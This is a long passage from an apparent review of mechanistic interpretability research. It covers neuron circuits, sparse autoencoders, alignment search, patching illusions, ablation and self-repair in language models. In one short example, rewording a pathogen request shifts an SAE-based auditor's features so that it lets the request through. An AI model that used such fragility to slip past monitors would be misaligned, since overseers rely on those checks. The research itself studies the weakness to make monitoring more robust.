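*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model is given an unfinished sentence, such as "The athlete that the managers like", and has to assign a higher probability to a singular verb than to a plural one. Each sentence is paired with another that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural. For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs to choose the neurons and another 40 to test them.

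They scored a circuit by its effect on *m*, the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the incorrect one:

faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit − *m* with nothing) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with nothing)

"Only the circuit" means that every neuron outside the circuit is fixed at its average activation, and "nothing" means that all neurons are. A perfect circuit scores 1. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps every other neuron. A perfect circuit has a completeness score of 0, because the remaining neurons should be unable to do the task.

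Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than SAE features. Arora and colleagues traced the difference to two choices, one of which was where to measure the neurons. Previous work had used the MLP layer's outputs, after the down-projection. Each output is a weighted sum over all the neurons in the layer, so a single active neuron can change every output. They used the activations *h* before the down-projection instead, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. The network and the behaviour were the same in both cases, so the difference in how distributed the computation looked came entirely from the choice of components.

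The other choice is how to decide which neurons matter. Ablating each neuron in turn would take too long, so researchers estimate its effect from the gradient, which is how much *m* changes for a tiny change in the neuron's activation. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the neuron's activation on one sentence and its activation on the counterpart. In deep networks this is slow and noisy. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which freezes the nonlinear parts of the network, such as the attention weights, at the values they take on the sentence in question. The rest is then close to a linear calculation, and one pass is enough to score every neuron *v*:

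score(*v*) = (*v* on the sentence − *v* on the counterpart) × gradient of *m* with respect to *v*

The researchers used the frozen network only to choose the neurons, then tested the resulting circuits on the original model. There, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, as good as circuits of the same size made of SAE features. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so the circuit contains roughly 0.04% of them. Neurons also did well when the method had no counterpart sentences, which matters because most text doesn't come in pairs.

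This is strong evidence that a small set of neurons can carry a behaviour, but the behaviour tested, agreement, is a simple choice between two verb forms in sentences built from templates. The ablations also covered only MLP neurons and left the attention heads working, while the IOI test did the reverse. Finally, starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness.

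Arora and colleagues also studied a task with an intermediate step. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Anthropic researchers had earlier used learned features to find such steps in another model. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons that contributed substantially to the answer. They picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital.

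Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen number changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, led the model to name a different state's capital. Changing the strength of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the dataset's 50 questions.

The 23 neurons are less than a tenth of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. The experiment shows that these neurons influence the answer in the expected way, but not what the other 234 contribute. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They propose grouping neurons automatically and improving the descriptions.

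### What a neuron adds, and how models recall facts

Most descriptions of neurons concern the texts that make them fire. Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, looked instead at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, so they used a tool called the J-lens to try to read its meaning directly.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The neuron's output adds "John" in both cases, but an automatic description of when it fires does not mention the name.

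In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This suggests that many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated inputs have a consistent effect on the output. It does not mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one kind of input, since the "John" neuron responds to at least two and still doesn't contribute two unrelated concepts at once.

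Shone and Dunlap also tested whether layers use different coordinates. If so, a vector that meant "John" in one layer would mean something else in another, and researchers would have to translate between layers to follow a circuit. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. That makes it easier to compare neurons from different parts of a model.

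Factual recall is the strongest evidence for premise 2. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed to make a model get a fact wrong. But most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled facts through several interpretable paths. So recall is distributed over neurons even though the neurons are interpretable. The paths could be backups, each able to produce the answer alone, or their effects could add together, with each raising the right answer's logit a little. We can't tell which from the number of neurons that have to be changed.

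None of this rules out superposition elsewhere in the network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream of a well-trained model that is close to full capacity, but not in the MLP neurons. The residual stream needs much more compression because it has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. If features overlapped in the neurons as well, Linsefors argues, the interference would become too noisy, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than the compression saved. She also cites a method for splitting a network's weights into separate parts, which yields fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

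If she is right, premise 2 could be false for MLP neurons but true for the coordinates of the residual stream. Neurons would then be good places to look for the steps of a computation, but the residual stream that connects them would still carry many overlapping features. A circuit includes both the steps and the connections between them, so it would still be hard to work out which neurons communicate with which.

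### Prompts and lists of features

Interpretations of neurons also depend on which texts researchers use. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that a major purpose of interpretability is to anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations, where a description that works on familiar text may fail. The post proposes tests on patterns a model must learn from the prompt, on gibberish, on tokens known to cause strange behaviour, on system prompts and on attempts to bypass a model's safety training. It also suggests that, at a minimum, an explanation should help a researcher predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

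There is some evidence that neurons can help outside ordinary text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of further-trained models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. These are practical successes, but one can detect or steer a behaviour without being able to explain how the model produces it.

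Critics of Cammarata's essay have made a similar point. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that the field understands less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. His estimate could be true even if 90% of neuron poles have one main job, as an audit found, because labeling each neuron does not explain how thousands of them interact to produce an answer.

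There may not even be a fixed list of features to label. The strong feature hypothesis is that a network's whole computation consists of operations on directions, each with a specific function and a meaning that people can understand in isolation. If this is true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the network. There is good evidence that networks represent many features as directions, but it does not follow that they represent everything this way.

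It is hard to decide how finely to divide concepts. "Dog" could be one feature or a combination of features for different breeds. The same problem arises in Cammarata's image networks. A small network may have one neuron for "car", while a larger one may instead have many neurons for specific cars. The car feature is then spread over neurons in the larger network, but the feature for each specific car is local. Whether premise 2 is true of that network depends on which of these one counts as features.

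Other parts of a computation may have no label that makes sense by itself. For example, a network could count how many times it has repeated an internal step. The count would be important to the computation without corresponding to anything in the input or output. A chess-playing network might move its knights legally because many small heuristics together produce legal moves, with no component that represents the rule. Even a correct description of each neuron would then not contain the rule. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit.

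Tigges and colleagues partly avoid these problems by defining a neuron's role by its connections to other neurons and treating the meaning of the texts that activate it as secondary. This definition allows for an internal counter, but it doesn't help much with tacit knowledge, where the property to be explained belongs to the whole group of neurons.

### What remains of premise 2

If premise 2 means that typical neurons have no describable role, it now looks doubtful for recent language models, at least where the neurons fire strongly on ordinary text. The evidence against it comes from several groups using different methods, and some of it, such as the repair test and the moved outputs, does not depend only on a person's impression that a neuron makes sense. The claim that a typical behaviour involves many neurons is much better supported. Factual recall usually involves many, and even choosing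 between "is" and "are" takes about 200.

The argument from distribution does not require neurons to be unreadable. Its conclusion would still follow if behaviours depended on many readable neurons and no small group could produce them alone. The agreement circuit shows why the meaning of "small" matters. It contains 0.04% of the model's neurons, so it is localised by any reasonable threshold relative to the size of the network, but a person would still struggle to keep track of 200 roles and the connections between them. A few neurons can also control a behaviour that many take part in, as the single "say a capital" neuron did for most of the questions about states.

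## Choosing other units: learned features, subspaces and weights

Premise 3 of the argument from distribution, that a feature spread over many components has no small carrier, can be false if we count directions or other units as the components instead of neurons. To find such units, researchers mainly train a second network to rewrite the activations, search for a subspace that acts like a variable in an algorithm they have proposed, or split up the weights instead of the activations. Each method can represent a spread-out feature as a single unit, but it is less certain that the original network computes with the units they find.

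### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

An SAE takes an activation *h*, such as the residual stream at one token, and converts it into a much longer list *z* that consists mostly of zeros. It then rebuilds the activation from that list:

*z* = *f*(*h*)
*ĥ* = *b* + *z*₁*v*₁ + *z*₂*v*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*v*ₘ

Here *f* is a single layer of artificial neurons, *b* is a list of constants, and each *v* is a fixed direction. Each direction is one SAE feature, and the matching *z* is its strength on this input. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

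average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₘ|)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features or large strengths, and λ sets the balance between them. The second term also shrinks the strengths of features that are present, so some newer SAEs instead keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

This objective has no term for meaning or for the original network's output. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore distinguishes four results that an SAE can achieve separately: recovering the true features, describing them correctly, finding the computation the model uses, and being useful for a task.

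A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so *h* in the first term becomes MLP(*x*), where *x* is the input. Unlike an SAE, which describes the network's state at one point, a transcoder can stand in for a step of the computation. This makes it easier to follow how one feature affects later ones.

### Circuits made of learned features

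Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAEs to build circuits in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained SAEs with 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, and wrote each activation as

*h* = *ĥ* + error

The error is the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, which is between 1 and 15% of the variance. Because Marks and colleagues kept it in the calculation, the rewritten network gave exactly the same outputs as the original. They then treated both features and errors as components, used gradients to estimate how much each one affected the behaviour, and kept those above a threshold.

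On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 of these components accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. However, those "neurons" were coordinates of layer outputs. Arora and colleagues later measured MLP neurons before the down-projection and found neuron circuits as small as the component circuits.

One circuit handled sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the relative clause and help move the number information to the end of the clause. Circuit analysis aims for this kind of description, but Marks and colleagues set a high threshold for inclusion to keep the circuit small enough to annotate. The resulting circuit had 86 components and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

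The error terms also matter more than their small share of the variance suggests. The model's performance collapsed when the errors of the residual-stream SAEs were removed. An error term contains everything the SAE missed and has no describable role, so a circuit that depends on it is only a partial explanation.

The features were still useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions on data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. Its accuracy on balanced data was 62%. After a person picked out the features that seemed irrelevant to the task and the researchers ablated them, accuracy rose to 88% without any new training data.

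Attribution graphs extend the approach to transcoders. Researchers replace the MLP layers with transcoders, run a prompt, and trace how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They can also add a correction for that prompt that makes the modified model match the original. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that such corrections partly defeat the purpose of reproducing the model's mechanism and not just its result on one input.

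### What a readable replacement loses

The most direct drawback is worse performance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that when OpenAI researchers replaced one layer of GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million features, the model did only as well as one trained with 10% of the compute.

Another drawback is that two SAEs trained on the same model and data can learn different features, as Ladner and Althoff note. The features also depend on how many the researcher asks for, because a larger SAE often splits one broad feature into several narrow ones. A specialised feature can also absorb part of a general one, so that the general feature stays off on inputs where its property is present. Some of these features may tell us little about what the model has learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe tests in which SAEs trained on networks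 with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those for trained networks.

Ladner and Althoff studied the effect of rewording a sentence. In their example, an auditor reads the strongest features of a request about growing a pathogen and blocks the request. After a small change of wording, the strongest features are about workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through.

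The test measured the overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after rewording, where 1 means the same features and 0 means none in common. For GPT-2's SAEs, changing one word to a synonym reduced the average overlap to 0.37, or about 11 of the 20 features shared. Rewriting the whole sentence reduced it to 0.13, or about five. GPT-2's transcoders were much more stable, at 0.79 and 0.54, but in Gemma 2 2B the SAEs were more stable than the transcoders.

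A search for examples of failure like these can miss worse ones. Ladner and Althoff therefore also computed guarantees. For one layer at a time, they built a region containing the activations for many rewordings of a sentence. They then used a program to prove that, everywhere in this region, each coordinate of the replacement's output was within some amount δ of the model's. Deliberate attacks gave a lower bound on the same worst-case difference.

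In GPT-2 the gap was substantial in every layer and grew in later ones. The lower limit grew too, so cautious proofs don't fully explain the trend. Training an SAE to do well over the whole region cut the proven limit by about 90%, so the results show a limitation of existing replacement networks but don't prove that faithful ones are impossible. Even after this training, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to survive rewording. Some of that instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of the one-word substitutions. The guarantees apply only to single layers because the proof method doesn't yet scale to a whole language model.

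### Searching for a variable

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm. Suppose a researcher thinks that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. For 17 + 25 the "carry" variable is 1, and for 30 + 47 it is 0. If someone set the carry to 0 in the first sum, the algorithm would output 32 instead of 42. The search for a matching part of the network goes as follows:

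1. Choose an activation, such as the residual stream at the last token in some layer.
2. Rotate it, so that each new coordinate is a weighted combination of the old ones, and assign the first few coordinates to the carry.
3. Run the model on "17+25=", but take those few coordinates from a run on "30+47=". Rotate back and let the later layers recompute.
4. Compare the answer with 32, and use gradient descent to adjust the rotation over many such pairs until the model's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.
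5. Test the result on pairs that played no part in the training.

The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model and the algorithm agree after the swap. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the outcome as a set of orthogonal subspaces, one for each variable, plus a remainder for activity that does not affect the behaviour.

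In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) developed a theory for quantities that share neurons with other quantities. A researcher translates the network into new variables, intervenes on them and translates the result back. DAS subspaces and SAE features are both variables of this kind.

The method has produced some of the clearest evidence against premise 3. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a small network, trained to judge whether pairs of objects are equal, carried out a simple symbolic algorithm exactly, but only in distributed representations. They also searched GPT-2 for the variable that records which of the two names in an IOI sentence comes first. One direction in the residual stream after layer 8 had an accuracy of about 70%. Each attention head in that layer scored 0% when searched separately, and the two most important heads together scored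 below 20%. So for this variable, the premise is false if the components are directions and close to true if they are heads.

This approach takes a lot of work. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that someone has to propose the algorithm first, and that the number of possible algorithms is vast. Each variable then needs its own input pairs and its own search over layers and token positions. The restriction to rotations also matters, because *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a proof that a sufficiently flexible translation can match any network to any algorithm. With such a translation, a perfect score would not be evidence that the network uses the proposed algorithm.

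### SAE features, coordinates and alignment search compared

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared these units directly. One half of it measures how well a method isolates a given variable. DAS learned its directions for each variable, while SAE features, principal components and single coordinates were fixed in advance, and training only chose which of them to swap. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

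| Units swapped | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question (Gemma 2) | Continent of a city (Gemma 2) | Carried one in addition (Llama 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 79 (96) | 75 (84) | 52 (66) |
| Single coordinates | 56 (76) | 63 (65) | 52 (64) |
| Principal components | 55 (74) | 63 (65) | 47 (61) |
| SAE features | 48 (57) | 64 (70) | 41 (60) |
| Whole activation | 43 (69) | 48 (64) | 35 (46) |

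DAS did best on most variables, as expected, since it was the only method that could fit its units to the variable. SAE features usually did no better than single coordinates of the residual stream, and often did worse, even though there is little reason to expect any one of those coordinates to have a role of its own. This is evidence against the idea that the SAEs had found the model's own variables, at least for the publicly available SAEs that the benchmark used.

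However, the benchmark tests variables that people thought of beforehand, so it doesn't measure an SAE's main advantage, which is that it can suggest features nobody was looking for. Low scores are also ambiguous. For example, no method convincingly isolated the carried 1, but the models may not use such a variable, or they may represent it in a way that no set of directions captures.

### Can a patch create the variable it finds?

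High scores can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that swapping a subspace can change the output in exactly the expected way through a route that the network doesn't normally use. They show this with a network that has three hidden neurons and returns its input *x*:

(*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*)
output = 0·*h*₁ + 2·*h*₂ + 1·*h*₃ = *x*

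The signal passes through *h*₃. The first neuron varies with the input, but nothing reads it, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Now suppose a researcher takes the input 1 and substitutes along a direction *v* of length 1, using the values from a run on the input 5. The rule is

patched *h* = *h* + (*v*·*h*′ − *v*·*h*)*v*

where *h*′ is the activation on the input 5. With *v* = (0.71, 0.71, 0), halfway between the first two neurons, the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The swap succeeds perfectly without touching *h*₃. The disconnected neuron supplied the difference between the inputs, and the dormant neuron turned it into an effect.

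Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for the order of the names in IOI sentences, once in the MLP neurons of layer 8, which the known circuit doesn't use, and once in the residual stream after that layer. The next table shows how much each substitution reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

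| Substitution | Reduction in logit difference | Answers that flip |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All neurons of the MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without the part that the name mover heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

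The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and substituting the entire layer doesn't push the model towards the wrong name at all. The residual-stream direction passes both tests. Misleading directions are possible in this MLP layer because the down-projection turns 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, which leaves at least three quarters of the layer's dimensions disconnected from its output. Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in any MLP layer that lies between two communicating components. They found one with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

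The same mechanism may explain why researchers can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing the weights of one MLP layer, even when other tests suggest that the layer doesn't store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that such edits are close to substitutions along one direction, and that in the middle layers of GPT2-XL they depend on the disconnected part of that direction. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores a fact.

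### The reply

Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They think these results reflect a property of distributed representations. Inputs make activations vary in certain directions, and there is no reason to expect later layers to use every part of those directions. Even a genuine representation will therefore usually have a disconnected part, which later layers ignore.

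Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the same toy network. Everyone agrees that (0, 0, 1), the direction of *h*₃, is genuine. The output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, so moving along (0, −1, 2) does not change it, and *h*₃'s direction has a component along (0, −1, 2). Removing that component leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they substitute along this remainder, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5. The test that Makelov and colleagues propose would therefore classify the genuine direction as an illusion.

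This calculation uses the shortened direction without rescaling it, but the substitution rule requires a direction of length 1. Rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length makes the output 5 again. The test still can't distinguish the two candidates, however, because the misleading direction now passes too. This network's output depends on a single direction, (0, 2, 1), and removing the disconnected part turns both candidates into that direction. The toy network is too simple for the test, but a real MLP layer writes to hundreds of dimensions, so the test can tell directions apart there.

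The reply is stronger on the experiments. The MLP direction in GPT-2 flipped only 4.2% of the answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as finding nothing. A large percentage reduction in the logit difference can also be trivial. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference has halved, but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that circuits often have several components pushing the same way, and that three with an effect of this size would change the answer. For factual recall, they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only have learned to return the other answer.

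There is also a deeper disagreement about units. One can rotate the toy network's hidden layer so that the misleading direction takes the place of *h*₃, and *h*₃ becomes part of a disconnected and dormant pair. Makelov and colleagues accept this, but they argue that in a real transformer the same rotation would mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, and that there is good evidence these have different functions.

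### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Both sides agree on what the patch does but disagree about whether the pathway it uses is part of the network's computation, so the best evidence would come from runs without a patch. A pathway is "dormant" only relative to a set of inputs, and one that never varies on IOI sentences might vary on other text. If the output then changed as it does under the patch, Wu and colleagues would be right to call the pathway latent structure. If the pathway stayed constant over a broad sample of ordinary text, the patch would have created the effect.

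A related test is to look for the source of the signal. Makelov and colleagues identified a direction in the residual stream and found that the S-inhibition heads write to it. In the known circuit, these heads send the position signal. Researchers can also randomise the layer's weights as a control. If a search still finds a strong direction, its success on the trained layer can't be evidence of something the layer learned.

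*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of replacing the whole activation at the same place. If patching the direction has a larger effect, some of that effect must come from combinations of activations that neither run produced. By this standard, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine has an inflated effect, because patching it flips 75% of the answers and replacing the whole residual stream flips 55%. The direction may represent the right variable but exaggerate its influence. Measuring the size of the change doesn't reveal this inflation, because patching one direction never moves the activation further than replacing all of it.

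*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by looking for subspaces that are as independent of each other as possible, rather than training for the effect. The misleading patches rely on splitting an activation into strongly dependent parts, so this method should not select them.

None of these checks is complete. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes misleading directions that need no disconnected part, because they rely on a real feature that the model doesn't use for the task. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* provides cases where the researchers know whether a patch works through the wrong mechanism, and scores detection methods on them. Scoring methods on known cases is probably the best way to find out which checks to trust.

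### Splitting the weights

A patch can push activations into combinations that the network never produces. Parameter decomposition begins with the weights, which are fixed, and divides them into parts that add up to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at Goodfire, write each weight matrix as

*W* = *U*₁*V*₁ᵀ + *U*₂*V*₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part, or subcomponent, reads the activation along one direction *V* and writes along another direction *U*. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which leaves room for features in superposition. Δ is the remainder of the matrix that the subcomponents don't capture, and training keeps it small.

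For every token, a helper network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is, from 0 to 1. Training lowers these estimates so that as few subcomponents as possible appear necessary, but the model's output has to stay nearly the same when the researchers ablate the unnecessary ones, fully or partly and in any combination. They can't try every combination, so they use random ones and search for those that change the output most. A further penalty discourages subcomponents that are necessary too often, since those are likely to combine several functions.

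The "any combination" rule helps detect hidden pathways, such as two parts with large but opposite effects that cancel. Removing both changes nothing, so a weaker rule might ignore them, but this rule counts both as necessary because removing either one alone would change the output. The rule is less informative about backup copies. If either of two parts would be enough, the method only has to mark one as necessary and can miss the other.

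Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each token. When they varied the number of subcomponents available from half to four times the original, the number used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a slightly stricter count, whereas the number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the number available. This is good evidence that subcomponents depend less on the researcher's settings than transcoder features do, although it doesn't show that separate runs find the same subcomponents.

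The method still has serious drawbacks. The original model's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.72 with all subcomponents but without Δ, and to 2.94 with only the necessary ones, about the same as the original model's loss after 12% of its training. When the researchers searched for damaging ablations for 160 steps instead of 20, the output no longer resembled the original. The method did better than transcoders at the same level of sparsity, but that advantage disappeared when both had the same training objective. Some subcomponents also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations. On the other hand, one decomposition covers the whole model, so a researcher doesn't need a new search for every behaviour.

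In the attention layers, most subcomponents had weights in several heads at once. Weights alone are only weak evidence of a shared computation, so Bushnaq and colleagues also examined how pairs of subcomponents interact. One pair makes tokens attend to those just before them, and it acts across multiple heads. In the IOI circuit, however, Wang and colleagues attributed the recording of the previous token to two heads. If larger models resemble this small one, describing a circuit as a list of whole heads may split some mechanisms across several entries and combine parts of different mechanisms in one entry.

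## What ablation shows and what redundancy hides

Researchers disagree about the right units, but they mostly test them in the same way, by removing a unit and measuring how much worse the network does. The ablation effect of a set of components *S* is the drop in a stated metric *m*:

effect(*S*) = *m*(intact network) − *m*(network with *S* ablated)

For IOI the metric is usually the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. Ablation can overstate a component's role, because some of the damage may come from the value that the researcher put in its place. It can also miss a component that the model normally uses, if a backup takes over when that component is ablated.

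### What an ablation removes and what it adds

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which an ablation does damage. Deletion removes information that the component carried about the input. In spoofing, the replacement value gives later layers false information or puts them in a state that never occurred in training.

A small example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose half of the sentences have singular subjects. A component outputs 10 for a singular subject and 12 for a plural one, and a later part subtracts 11, which gives −1 or 1. The table shows the average squared change in the later part's result.

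| Ablation | Replacement value | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 122 |
| Resample | 10 or 12, from a random sentence | 2 |
| Mean | 11 | 1 |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage, here also 11 | 1 |

All four methods remove the same information, so deletion accounts for a change of at most 1, and spoofing accounts for the rest. Zero ablation pushes the result to −11, far from anything the later part normally produces. Resampling uses only realistic values, but half the time the value is for the wrong kind of subject.

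Mean ablation can also be misleading. If a component's output *h* is 0 or 2 equally often, and a later part of the network computes (*h* − 1)², the result is 1 either way. Mean ablation sets *h* to 1, a value the component never outputs, and changes the result to 0.

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which uses gradient descent to find the constant that keeps the ablated model's outputs closest to the original ones. No other replacement that ignores the input can have a smaller effect. A random replacement has the average effect of the constants it draws from, which can't be smaller than the effect of the best constant.

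"Optimal ablation for interpretability" compared ablation methods on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small. For the median attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation had 33% of the effect of mean ablation, 18% of the effect of resampling and 11% of the effect of zero ablation. By this measure, about nine tenths of a typical zero-ablation effect does not come from losing the component's information.

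The choice of ablation method also changes which components look important. Li and Janson compared several methods with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names, so that most of the context stays consistent. Zero ablation's ranking of components had a correlation of only 0.59 with the counterfactual ranking, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

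Optimal ablation, however, measures only the information that varies within the chosen set of prompts, because a constant can supply anything the prompts have in common. If a head only signaled that the next word is a name, the best constant would provide that signal on every IOI prompt, and the head would seem unimportant.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place the different replacements on one scale. They take two prompts that differ in a single respect and compute

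dose = 2 × (midpoint of the two activations − replacement) / (activation on the other prompt − activation on this one)

A dose of 1 leaves the component as it was, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 inserts the other prompt's value. In the example above, for a singular sentence paired with a plural one, mean ablation is a dose of 0, resampling is 1 or −1, and zero ablation is 11. Researchers who use the standard methods don't choose the dose, which depends on the data and differs from one pair of prompts to the next.

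### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers in the IOI circuit because ablating the name movers did surprisingly little harm. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backup heads' contribution to the right answer rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Ablation alone would therefore suggest that the name movers provide only about a tenth of the model's preference for the right name.

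In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar in factual recall. They compared each layer's ablation effect with its direct effect, which is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. In Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also harm any later layers that use its output.

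This happened because later layers changed their output. In one example, when the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18 with outputs from other prompts, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally suppress the top answer, suppressed it less. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, though they note that the repair was only partial on average. The model learned these backups even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so would encourage backups.

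Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens in Pythia-1B. They define

self-repair = change in the logit of the right token − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, in models of several families and sizes. It was rarely complete, and it varied so much between tokens that the model sometimes did better without the head.

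Some of this repair, possibly 30%, needs no other head or neuron at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division boosts everything that remains. If the size before the ablation is *r* times the size after it, then for a head in the last layer, with nothing else able to respond,

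change in logit = (*r* − 1) × original logit + *r* × change in direct effect

With an original logit of 20, a direct effect of 0.3 and *r* = 1.02, the first term is 0.4 and the second is about −0.31, so removing a helpful head would raise the logit slightly. Rushing and Nanda saw such increases in Pythia-160M, where zero ablation in particular could change the stream's size a lot.

### Is self-repair redundancy?

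Self-repair isn't necessarily redundancy, because later components can offset some of the damage without being able to produce the behaviour themselves.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) separate the sources of repair after ablation in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They zero-ablated heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models, which ranged from 410 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same data in the same order. Part of the repair came from copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of whatever name the model is about to predict. These have less to suppress when the retrieval heads write less. The rest came from other heads and MLP layers that contributed more than before, and from the change in the residual stream's size.

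To compare the sizes fairly, the researchers chose ablations that removed about the same amount of direct contribution from each model. They then repeated the ablations while holding the responding heads at their normal outputs. The table gives the results in logits for three of the models.

| Model | Contribution removed | Drop in logit difference | Drop with backup heads held | Drop with backup and copy-suppression heads held |
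|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
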